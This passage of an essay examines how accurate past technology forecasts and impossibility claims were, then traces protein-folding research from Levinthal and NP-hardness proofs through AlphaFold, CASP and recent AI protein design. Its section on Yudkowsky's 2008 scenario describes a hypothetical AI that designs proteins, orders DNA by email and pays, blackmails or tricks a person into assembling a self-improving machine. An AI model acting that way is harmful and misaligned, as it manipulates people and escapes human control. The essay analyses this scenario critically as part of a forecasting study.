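Much of the variation comes from the scoring rules. The 70% figure for the Japanese surveys includes topics that came only partly true. The share that had fully come true after about 20 years fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, according to IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The Army scientists gave a forecast full marks if anyone in the world had a tested system by 2020. By contrast, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened near the predicted date, which meant within six years for a 20-year forecast.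 Only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead passed. They also found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, and that forecasters are as likely to expect it too late as too early.

Judges also disagree about how accurate a forecaster has been. Karnofsky calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", while Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, puts his accuracy at 7%. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu thinks futurists' record is quite bad overall.

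Forecasts about information technology do better than forecasts about physical machinery. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were right for computers and communication, and fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggests that steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967. A microscopic factory is physical machinery without such a trend, so forecasts about computers are a poor guide to whether one could be built.

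None of these studies measures how often people achieve feats that experts had dismissed. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they call a "profound limitation" and say other studies share. The closest evidence is in Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which checked predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

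This partly supports Clarke's law, because it suggests that people who expected no change were often wrong. But the law says that experts are almost always right about what is possible and usually wrong about what is impossible, and Wise found no such gap. He also found that expertise made little difference. People can also expect the status quo to continue without thinking that change is impossible. Someone in 1900 could have expected people to keep travelling by train without thinking that aeroplanes would never fly.

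The result would also depend on which impossibility claims went on the list. Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel was an easy one to get right. A researcher who included a thousand predictions like this would conclude that doubters are nearly always right, while one who included only claims about controversial new inventions might conclude the opposite.

### Scoring a 50% default

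Greenblatt suggests that, given enough intelligence, a physically possible feat has perhaps a 50% chance by default. This is a forecast, so we can score it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Somebody who says 50% for every doubted feat is always wrong by 0.5, so she scores 0.25 whatever happens. Somebody who always says 5% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, for each feat that fails and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each one that succeeds. If a fraction *f* of the feats succeed, his average score is

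0.9025*f* + 0.0025(1 − *f*) = 0.0025 + 0.9*f*

This equals 0.25 when *f* is 0.275. He therefore does worse than her only if more than 27.5% of the doubted feats come true. (The break-even point is always halfway between the two probabilities.)

| Share of doubted feats that come true | Always saying 5% | Always saying 50% | Always saying the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
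| 10% | 0.093 | 0.25 | 0.090 |
| 27.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.453 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both people may think that history supports them, but neither knows what share of past impossibility claims proved wrong, and that share determines which of them is the better forecaster. The examples of Newcomb and Comte show that it is above zero, but not whether it is 5% or 50%. Someone who holds the strict form says only that a feat is not ruled out, so she gives no probability and has no Brier score. She doesn't need to know the share, but she also can't claim that history makes the feat likely.

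We can't calculate Brier scores for most historical doubters, because they gave no probabilities. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, calls the measure inappropriate for old predictions like Asimov's and scores them simply as right, wrong or in between. But someone could estimate how often doubters were wrong by collecting every claim of impossibility from a source such as the scientific journals of the 1950s and checking what happened. Software could do much of the reading. When Spicer had an OpenAI model extract predictions from one of Asimov's articles, it found 10 of the 14 that human readers had found.

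Even a good estimate of how often claims of impossibility proved wrong would describe only what humans achieved in a few decades. A superintelligence with the same time and resources should achieve at least as much, since it could use the methods that worked for us. However, the feats people doubt today may be harder than those they doubted in 1950, because the easier ones are no longer in doubt.

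## Protein folding before AlphaFold: the doubts and the prediction

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding, and he has since said that people doubted this could be done. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of proteins very accurately. People who decline to rule out what a superintelligence could do often cite this as a recent case of doubters being wrong, so it matters what Yudkowsky and the doubters claimed.

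A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds with different side chains. A typical protein has a few hundred of them. In water the chain folds, often within seconds, into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded proteins in a test tube and found that the proteins refolded without help. So for many proteins, the sequence of amino acids is enough to determine the shape.

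People use "the protein folding problem" as a name for three different tasks:

- Structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. Given the 129 amino acids of the lysozyme in egg white, a program has to work out where each atom ends up.
- Explaining the folding process means working out how the chain gets into that shape, including which parts form first and why it sometimes goes wrong.
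- Protein design means finding a sequence whose folded protein performs a chosen function, such as breaking down a particular pollutant.

Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. The chemist Lynn Kamerlin says in an article from Georgia Tech that researchers can now predict what a protein will look like but can't say how it reaches that shape. Design can be easier than prediction because a designer can stick to proteins that behave predictably. But a designed protein also has to do its job, and even a perfect prediction of its shape may not show how well it will speed up a reaction.

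### Levinthal's argument

The best-known reason to think folding is hard comes from the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), the notes of a talk, he considered a protein with 150 amino acids, whose backbone can rotate in 300 places. He said that even if we specified the angles only roughly, there would be 10<sup>300</sup> possible configurations, which corresponds to ten settings for each rotation. Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, and he estimated that they could try at most about 10<sup>8</sup> configurations in that time.

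Later writers usually do the calculation for a chain of 100 amino acids. If each one can take three shapes, the chain has 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. If it tries a new one every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), it needs 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> years to try them all, and the universe is only 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub gives estimates of between 2 and 100 shapes per amino acid, which lead to very different times:

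| Shapes per amino acid | Shapes for the whole chain | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 billion years |
| 3 | 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> years |
| 10 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>80</sup> years |
| 100 | 10<sup>200</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>180</sup> years |

Even the shortest of these is about three times the age of the universe. Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the Lowest Free Energy Conformation of a Protein Is an NP-Hard Problem*, give a figure of 10<sup>27</sup> years, which matches a calculation using three shapes per amino acid and ten trillion tries per second. They credit the figure to Levinthal, although his example was a longer chain and he didn't calculate a time.

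Levinthal concluded that proteins don't find their folded shape by searching at random. He suggested that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form small structures that guide the rest of the folding.

Guidance can make a search much faster. Suppose a bicycle lock has 100 dials with three positions each. A thief who gets no feedback until every dial is right faces 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> combinations. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he needs at most 200 turns. A folding protein gets less reliable guidance, because the best position for one amino acid depends on the others. But Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated in 1992 that a modest preference for the right positions would be enough to make the folding time realistic.

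Dill and Chan (1997) go further in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, writing that "the Levinthal paradox is not a real problem". They compare a random search to a ball rolling around a flat golf course until it happens to fall into the hole, and real folding to skiers who start at different points on a mountainside and take different routes down to the same valley.

Levinthal's calculation therefore rules out only trying shapes at random. It leaves open whether a computer could find the right shape another way, just as Rutherford's point about protons left open the possibility of a chain reaction with neutrons.

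### The NP-hardness proofs

In the 1990s computer scientists looked for an argument that would apply to every method. Many researchers assumed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is the most stable one at a given temperature, so predicting its structure means searching for that shape. Ngo and Marks (1992), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, noted that without suitable analysis nobody could rule out an efficient method that searched more selectively than trying every shape. They proved that a version of the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every instance. Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of Protein Folding*, and Unger and Moult proved similar results for other models.

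Unger and Moult treat a protein as a string of beads in a cubic grid, where each bead is an amino acid. Consecutive beads must be in touching cells, and no two beads can share a cell. Each pair of beads adds some energy, depending on their types and how far apart they are. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy.

Unger and Moult show that finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Suppose a host is seating guests along one side of a long table and wants close friends to sit near each other. For each pair of guests, he multiplies the strength of their friendship by the distance between their seats, then adds up the results and looks for the seating order with the smallest total. Unger and Moult represent each guest as a bead and join these beads with long strings of neutral ones, so that the chain can reach every seating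 order. They choose the energy rule so that any fold that puts a guest outside the row of seats has too much energy to be the lowest. A fast way to find the lowest-energy fold would therefore also find the best seating order, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every guest list.

This proof needs a different kind of bead for every guest and an energy rule made for the purpose. Real proteins have only 20 main kinds of amino acid and all obey the same physics. The strings of neutral beads also make the chains very long. Ten guests need a chain of 298 beads, about as long as a typical protein, but a laptop can quickly check all 3.6 million ways to seat ten people. Fifty guests would need 7,498 beads, more than almost any protein has amino acids. The proof therefore doesn't show that chains of ordinary length are hard to fold, although some might be.

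Unger and Moult argue that if their simple model is hard, more realistic models must be even harder. This doesn't follow, because a simple model's hard cases may involve sequences or forces that don't exist in nature.

Two proofs from 1998 use a model with only two kinds of bead, those that avoid water and those that don't. The energy falls by one unit whenever two water-avoiding beads are in adjacent cells without being next to each other on the chain. In real proteins, water-avoiding amino acids do tend to gather on the inside. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) proved the same for a flat grid.

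The model still leaves out most of the chemistry, including the shapes of the side chains and the angles of a real backbone's bends. The proofs also concern finding the best fold for every possible sequence. A fast method from 1995 guarantees at least three-eighths of the maximum number of contacts on the three-dimensional grid. A fold that only met that guarantee would be a poor prediction of a real protein's shape, but the guarantee covers even the hardest sequences, and a method may do much better on ordinary ones.

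Pierce and Winfree (2002) proved in *Protein Design is NP-hard* that a common version of protein design is hard too. In this version, the designer fixes the shape of the backbone and looks for the side chains that give the lowest energy. They remark that biologists in the field had never doubted that the problem was seriously difficult. But a designer doesn't need the best possible sequence if another one works.

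### Why real proteins fold anyway

The standard reply to these proofs is that a protein only has to reach a shape stable enough to last, which doesn't have to be its lowest-energy shape. Evolution has kept sequences that reliably fold into such shapes.

Levinthal said much the same before any of the proofs existed. In *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (Levinthal, 1968), he wrote that if the final shape turned out to have the lowest energy, this would be a result of evolution, not physical chemistry. He also doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would have a unique shape.

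His evidence included a bacterial enzyme. Some mutant bacteria produced a working version of it only when they grew below 37°C, but once formed, the enzyme survived at up to 90°C. If a protein settles into whatever shape is most stable, we would expect the enzyme to form at the higher temperatures too. The slow step turned out to be the joining of two chains, so this is weaker evidence about how a single chain folds. In 1998 David Agard and colleagues found a clearer case, an enzyme that is less stable folded than unfolded. It folds with the help of an extra segment, and without that segment folding would take about 1,800 years.

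Unger and Moult accept most of this reply. They infer from their proof that natural folding can't be a search for the lowest-energy state, and they suggest why many proteins may reach it anyway.

Yudkowsky gave too strong a version of the reply in an online discussion in 2013. He wrote that protein folding "cannot be NP-hard", because physics isn't known to solve NP-hard problems and folding involves no new physics. Other commenters pointed out that NP-hardness is a property of a general problem, not of a physical event. One of them put it better, saying that the universe "just needs to fold proteins" and doesn't need a method that works quickly in the worst case.

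*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects that evolution's success is weak evidence about how hard the underlying problem is. Evolution had billions of years and ran an enormous number of trials in parallel, and all we know is that the sequences it kept happen to fold. This is a good objection to the claim that protein design must be easy because evolution did it, but it is weaker when applied to structure prediction, because the proteins biologists most want to understand are the ones evolution kept.

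Yudkowsky had a better argument in the same 2013 discussion. A commenter had suggested that, in the worst case, folding might behave like a secure hash, a function that turns a text into a string of characters that changes completely if one letter of the text changes. Predicting a protein's shape would then require a simulation that takes a lot of computation, with no shortcuts. Yudkowsky replied that evolution improves proteins by changing one amino acid at a time, and could never have made gradual progress if each change scrambled the result. So similar sequences must often give similar proteins, and a program can learn from that regularity. This is a good reason to reject the worst case, though it doesn't show how much a program could learn.

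There was also direct evidence that computers could simulate the physics of folding, at least for small proteins. A program has to recalculate the forces on every atom about every two femtoseconds of simulated time, so a millisecond of folding takes around 500 billion steps. That takes a lot of computing, but nowhere near 10<sup>28</sup> years. By 2011 D. E. Shaw Research had used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly.

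A protein's sequence doesn't always determine how it folds, however. Another commenter in 2013 described a laboratory that had rewritten a gene so the cell would read it much faster, without changing the protein's sequence. The protein misfolded and didn't work, because one part of the chain hadn't finished folding before the next part emerged and interfered with it. Anyone planning to make new proteins from a computer would have to allow for surprises like this.

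### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

Yudkowsky's scenario is in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, so that it experiences a year every 31 seconds. To such a mind, human hands would seem unbearably slow, and it would want tools that act on the world much faster. He suggests that it might look for a way to build molecular machines, and describes "one imaginable fast pathway":

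1. The AI cracks protein folding, to the extent that it can write DNA sequences whose proteins "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction".
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a primitive machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
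5. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, which build better ones still.

The first step is to design several proteins that work together in a beaker, which goes well beyond designing a single protein with a chosen shape. A program that only predicted the shapes of natural proteins would not be enough. Yudkowsky later agreed, when someone objected that AlphaFold 2 hadn't fully solved folding. He replied that his scenario requires solving the version of the problem where you put in a chemical function and get out a protein that performs it in its surroundings.

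Yudkowsky hedges repeatedly in the passage. He says he doesn't know the shortest path, because he hasn't had eons to think about it. He calls the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of", lists ways it might be improved, and adds "I do not know. I am not that smart." Just before he starts speculating, he warns that each added detail makes a story less likely, even when the detail makes the story sound more convincing.

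He estimates that the whole scenario might "imaginably" take about a week, starting when the AI becomes able to solve protein folding. He doesn't argue in the passage that it will gain this ability, or give a date or probability, so the passage is not much of a forecast about folding. But it shows that in 2008 he considered a solution plausible enough to build a scenario on.

Researchers had already designed new proteins by that time. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Its real structure closely matched the design, and it stayed folded near the boiling point of water. In 2008 Baker's group reported eight designed enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme performs. The enzymes worked only weakly, but the researchers made one more than 200 times as effective by adding random mutations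 and selecting the best results. This supports the idea that a superintelligence could design useful proteins, but also suggests why it might need to test them in a laboratory.

### What he remembers people saying

Since 2021, Yudkowsky has described the reaction to his scenario in online comments. In one, he wrote that he was on record as early as 2008 as expecting superintelligences to solve protein folding, and that some people objected, "But how do you know that's solvable?" In another, he said people had told him in 2008 that a superintelligence was incredibly unlikely to be able to solve it. He added that structure prediction had seemed to him the hardest or least likely step on the path to molecular machines.

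He also recalled arguing only that the problem would be solvable for specially chosen proteins, not for natural ones. A superintelligence could choose proteins that fold especially predictably, with steep energy slopes leading towards the right shape. The 2008 passage doesn't state this restriction but is consistent with it, since the AI there writes its own sequences and can choose the ones it understands best. The argument is also a good one. A commenter made it in 2013, saying that an AI could design a protein with such a strong tendency to fold that it wouldn't need a perfect simulation. Top7, a real protein, has some of this robustness.

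"Expecting" is stronger than anything in the passage, where Yudkowsky only calls the pathway imaginable. He may well have expected it, and may have told people so at the time, but a reader couldn't tell from the chapter alone how confident he was.

We know of the sceptics of 2008 only from his account, and in these comments he doesn't name them or point to anything they wrote. He was also recalling the conversations more than ten years later, after AlphaFold 2 had succeeded. He is probably right that some people were sceptical, because doubts about protein folding were common, but we can't check how strong their doubts were or which of the three problems they had in mind.

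Even on his account, nobody said a solution was impossible. Asking how he knew the problem was solvable was reasonable, since the scenario assumed a solution. A good answer would have been that cells fold proteins all the time using ordinary physics. That is a strong reason to think prediction was possible in principle, but a weaker reason to think anybody could design a set of proteins that worked together on the first attempt. Saying that a superintelligence was incredibly unlikely to succeed was much bolder. It looks like a mistake if the people who said it meant structure prediction, but AlphaFold 2 didn't show they were wrong if they meant the first step of the scenario.

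### Doubts that people wrote down

The scientific papers of the 1990s give a better record of what experts thought. Ngo and Marks describe the intractability of protein folding as a widely held belief that still needed analysis. Unger and Moult wrote in 1993 that nobody had ever reproduced a protein's structure by calculation alone and that the general problem was "still beyond our capabilities". Even so, they called better methods of prediction more important than ever, because biologists knew tens of thousands of protein sequences but only hundreds of structures. Moult evidently didn't think his proof made such work pointless, since the next year he helped to found CASP, a regular contest in structure prediction that AlphaFold 2 later won.

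The doubts closest to the ones Yudkowsky remembers come from discussions on LessWrong in 2012 and 2013. In 2012 a researcher who worked on molecular motors, the proteins that carry cargo around cells, wrote that an AI "can't deduce how to create nanorobots" from existing knowledge. When another commenter pressed the point, the researcher said this wasn't a claim of absolute certainty, but argued that research had always run into unforeseen obstacles and that a simulation can't include a problem nobody knows about.

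The same researcher also argued that simulating the construction of a self-copying machine would take too much computing. Programs that calculated how a single short protein folds already had to take major shortcuts, so their results had only some probability of being right. A self-copying machine would be far larger. The researcher wrote that even an AI a trillion times faster than all the world's computers combined would need decades or centuries to simulate the machine's construction precisely. Others in the discussion doubted that the simulation had to be so precise, since evolution and engineers both succeed with less precision.

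In 2013, a commenter roughly estimated how long an AI would take to design molecular machines, starting from the computing power that Baker's group had used for its enzymes. Assuming computers from twenty years later and much better algorithms, the commenter arrived at about ten minutes. The estimates differ so much mainly because one person assumed that the AI would have to simulate every atom and the other guessed that it could take enormous shortcuts. Neither had much evidence about which shortcuts exist.

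In 2012 somebody argued that because models of folding are generally at least NP-hard, extra computing power would bring diminishing returns. A commenter with a doctorate in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, replied that useful sequences are a tiny fraction of all sequences. Most random ones would produce "a gummy mess", and cells destroy many of the proteins that misfold. In 2013 another commenter accepted that the worst case doesn't matter in nature, but thought that an AI designing arbitrary proteins might have to deal with it. Yudkowsky answered that nature had produced ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, without solving any hard cases of NP-hard problems, and asked why an improved ribosome would require solving them. His question doesn't prove that it wouldn't, but nobody in the discussion gave an example of a useful protein that would.

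The strongest claim in these discussions that something can't be done was about nanorobots, not protein structures. The discussions also took place four or five years after the conversations Yudkowsky remembers, so they can't confirm what anyone told him in 2008.

One of the doubters of 2012, a commenter with a background in biology, made a very good forecast. The commenter said that attempts to calculate folding atom by atom had fallen "woefully short", and compared the problem to chess. Nobody can list every chess position, but computers beat the best human players by using approximations, rules of thumb and sometimes machine learning. The commenter thought we might one day fold proteins in the same way, without modelling each atom.

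## Protein folding since AlphaFold: what was solved and who was right

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, did roughly what the 2012 commenter had hoped for. It learned from patterns in data, and many of its predicted structures were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. We can be confident of this because it was tested in a contest where nobody could look up the answers.

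### The CASP contest

The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure, or soon will, tell the organisers before they publish it. The organisers release the amino-acid sequence, and contestants send in their predicted structures. Independent assessors then score the predictions blindly against the measured structures, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes.

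The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can, then calculates the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores about 84.

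Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who builds prediction programs himself, gives a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020):

| Score | What the prediction gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Nothing (random predictions score this) |
| About 50 | The rough path of the chain |
| About 70 | The path of the chain, accurately |
| Above 90 | Nearly all the details, including the side chains |
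| Above 95 | As much as a laboratory measurement would |

DeepMind first entered in 2018 with the original AlphaFold, which made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins. AlQuraishi considered this fast but fairly normal progress. He guessed that the median score would reach between 70 and 90 in about four years, and he didn't expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

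AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Only five of the 93 predictions AlQuraishi examined scored below 70. Two of the five proteins may not have a well-defined shape, and the other three normally join up with other chains, which AlphaFold 2 wasn't built to predict.

AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, leaving out the worst 5% of each structure, and the next-best method's was 2.8 Å, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. CASP also ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions is above the average for that protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244 and the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 92, and that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions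 were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were on the assessment team, call the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

AlQuraishi had wondered whether the 2020 proteins were just easy, but the organisers found that they were harder than those in the previous few contests. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after its training data ended, leaving out any that closely resembled a protein in the training data, and the median error was 1.46 Å.

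### How AlphaFold 2 works

Researchers had two main ways to predict a protein's structure. They could simulate the physics, which took too much computing for all but small proteins, or look for clues in evolution, as AlphaFold 2 mostly does.

AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related sequences. Human haemoglobin, for example, has relatives in horses, chickens and fish. AlphaFold then lines up the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position along the chain.

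The alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain touch. For example, a positively charged amino acid at position 20 might attract a negatively charged one next to it in the folded protein, at position 85. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes position 85 positive would repair the damage. Over millions of years, the two columns of the alignment therefore tend to change together, even though the positions are 65 places apart on the chain. *Starting at Go*, a short history of the field, describes this as one of the foundational ideas researchers turned to once it became clear that physics alone would not be accurate enough.

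Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of columns, used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, and then ran a separate procedure to find a shape with those distances. AlphaFold 2 keeps the whole alignment and uses one network for every step up to the finished structure.

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One comes from the alignment. The other holds, for every pair of positions, the network's current information about how those two amino acids are placed relative to each other. The network updates both tables with attention, a technique also used in language models, in which it learns how much weight to give each piece of information when updating another. For instance, it may learn to ignore a row of the alignment that isn't related to the protein. Patterns in the alignment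 change the table of pairs, which in turn changes the weights for the alignment, and this happens 48 times.

Some of the updates involve three amino acids at a time. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. A program that predicts every distance separately can break this rule and describe a shape that couldn't exist. Updating the pairs in triangles helps the network avoid these contradictions.

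The second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece with a position and a direction. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network then moves and turns them. At first it can break the chain, because otherwise correcting one part would drag the rest out of place. It also predicts the angles of the side chains and estimates how accurate each part of the structure is. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back into the network and repeats this a few times.

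DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that had measured structures for about 100,000 different proteins. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. Jumper and colleagues say that this improved accuracy considerably, but that the network could reach high accuracy when trained on the measured structures alone.

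Each of those structures took months or years of laboratory work. If the average was six months, the collection represents about 50,000 years of work. AlphaFold 2 reduced the need for such experiments only because other people had already done a huge number of them.

### What has improved since 2020

In 2022 CASP contestants adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict complexes of several protein chains, with far more accurate results than before. In 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

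AlphaFold 3 was only a modest improvement over AlphaFold 2, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 contest, CASP16. Accuracy on single proteins had hardly changed since 2022. The organisers think most of these predictions are already as close to the measured structures as measurement errors allow. In a few cases, the predictions helped to find mistakes in the measured structures. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group found the right overall fold for every target.

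Progress on protein complexes and drug-like molecules has continued, but less dramatically. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat all the contestants at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, though the field's predictions still often fall short of experimental accuracy. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that several open models released in 2026, including ESMFold2, beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's tests. The company also says that many earlier models did worse under independent testing than their makers had reported, which is a good reason to prefer blind contests. Callaway and Naddaf's *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) describes a public atlas, produced with ESMFold2, that greatly increases the number of proteins with a predicted structure.

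The latest contest, CASP17, held its conference in Rome at the end of 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *Chinese Team Takes Several Firsts in Protein Structure Prediction Contest*, a Chinese-language article for the news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for several kinds of complex. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their report whether predictions have become more accurate since 2024.

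### What still fails

Complexes are still much harder to predict than single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially difficult, and three of the eight in the CASP16 contest got poor scores. The immune system makes a new antibody within weeks, so the antibody and its target have no long history of matching mutations from which a program could learn where they touch.

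Large proteins are also harder to predict. In CASP16, 21 structures had a best score below 90, and 18 of those came from targets of at least 500 amino acids. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both usually did badly unless someone had already measured a similar structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is mainly because there are far fewer measured structures of RNA than of proteins to learn from.

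It is less clear how much accuracy suffers when a protein has few known relatives. The organisers of CASP17 (CASP, 2026) list such proteins, including many from viruses and parasites, among the critical weaknesses of current methods. But AlQuraishi noted that AlphaFold 2 seemed to do well even with few relatives, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a minor effect in 2024. They warn that very few proteins in that contest lacked relatives, so it provided little evidence on the question.

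Many proteins don't keep one shape. A protein that pumps sodium out of a cell opens first towards the inside and then towards the outside, and a prediction of one of these shapes doesn't show how it gets to the other. Other proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. CASP16 tested predictions of alternative shapes on a small number of molecules, and the results were generally poor unless a similar structure was available.

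The folding process itself remains unexplained. AlphaFold 2 produces a series of intermediate structures as it runs, and for one viral protein in the 2020 contest the structure changed several times before it came out right. But these intermediates are predictions from a network trained on finished structures, and nothing in its training made them follow the order in which a real protein folds. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that solving the folding process might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

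He distinguished it from most of the other gaps, which he thought had become engineering problems. In engineering, he argued, experts know what pieces they need but may lack the resources to put them together. In science, they may not know whether the goal can be reached at all. He admitted that he couldn't estimate how long structure prediction would take, even though he thought he understood the problem well. This is a good reason to be cautious about saying that something can't be done, or that it will be done soon.

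### Designing proteins that do something

Yudkowsky's scenario needed an AI that could design proteins for particular jobs. The easiest job to test is binding, in which a protein attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do.

In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, had designed small binding proteins for 15 targets. After the initial instructions, people gave the models no scientific help. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran existing design programs, and picked 30 designs per target in each run. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, compared with a typical rate that Anthropic puts at 10–15%. At least one design bound for 14 of the 15 targets.

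Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, is less impressed. He points out that the models used existing tools and that a protein-design expert had evidently written the 16,000 words of instructions. The targets were well known, so the models could have looked up which methods had worked on each. He doesn't think the models advanced the field. He may be right, but the proteins still bound, so his criticism matters more for judging the AI's originality than for whether anyone can design such proteins.

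In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that the company's general-purpose models had designed by reasoning and writing code. Specialised programs still supplied the amino-acid sequences for the small binding proteins and chose which ones to test, as the Chinese news site Phoenix explains in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Protein Design Preprint* (2026). The models also redesigned parts of proteins that already bind, which is easier.

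| What the AI designed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| New binding proteins for 15 targets (Anthropic) | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |
| New binding proteins for five targets (OpenAI) | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies (OpenAI) | 128 of 182 (70%) |
| New sequences for fragments of five antibody drugs (OpenAI) | 179 of 272 (66%) |

The first two rows aren't a fair comparison between the companies because they used different targets, and success depends heavily on the target. More than half of OpenAI's 35 successes were for a single target and another target had only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI Designs Proteins with GPT-6* (2026). Anthropic's success rates ranged from 0% to 90% across targets.

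The same report says that OpenAI's models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. They can therefore do some useful design without being good at prediction.

Binding is among the simplest things a protein can do. An enzyme also has to hold a molecule in the right position and speed up a reaction. Enzyme design has improved too, but the progress is harder to measure. In October 2026 Baker's institute and the chip company NVIDIA released a design program called RFD4-Proteina. On computer benchmarks it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier programs, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026). One researcher at the institute used it to design an enzyme that breaks down a pesticide. The design took a few days, and the enzyme worked many times better than his previous best, which had taken months. The announcement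 gives no overall success rate for enzymes in the laboratory.

### Only the proteins that evolution kept?

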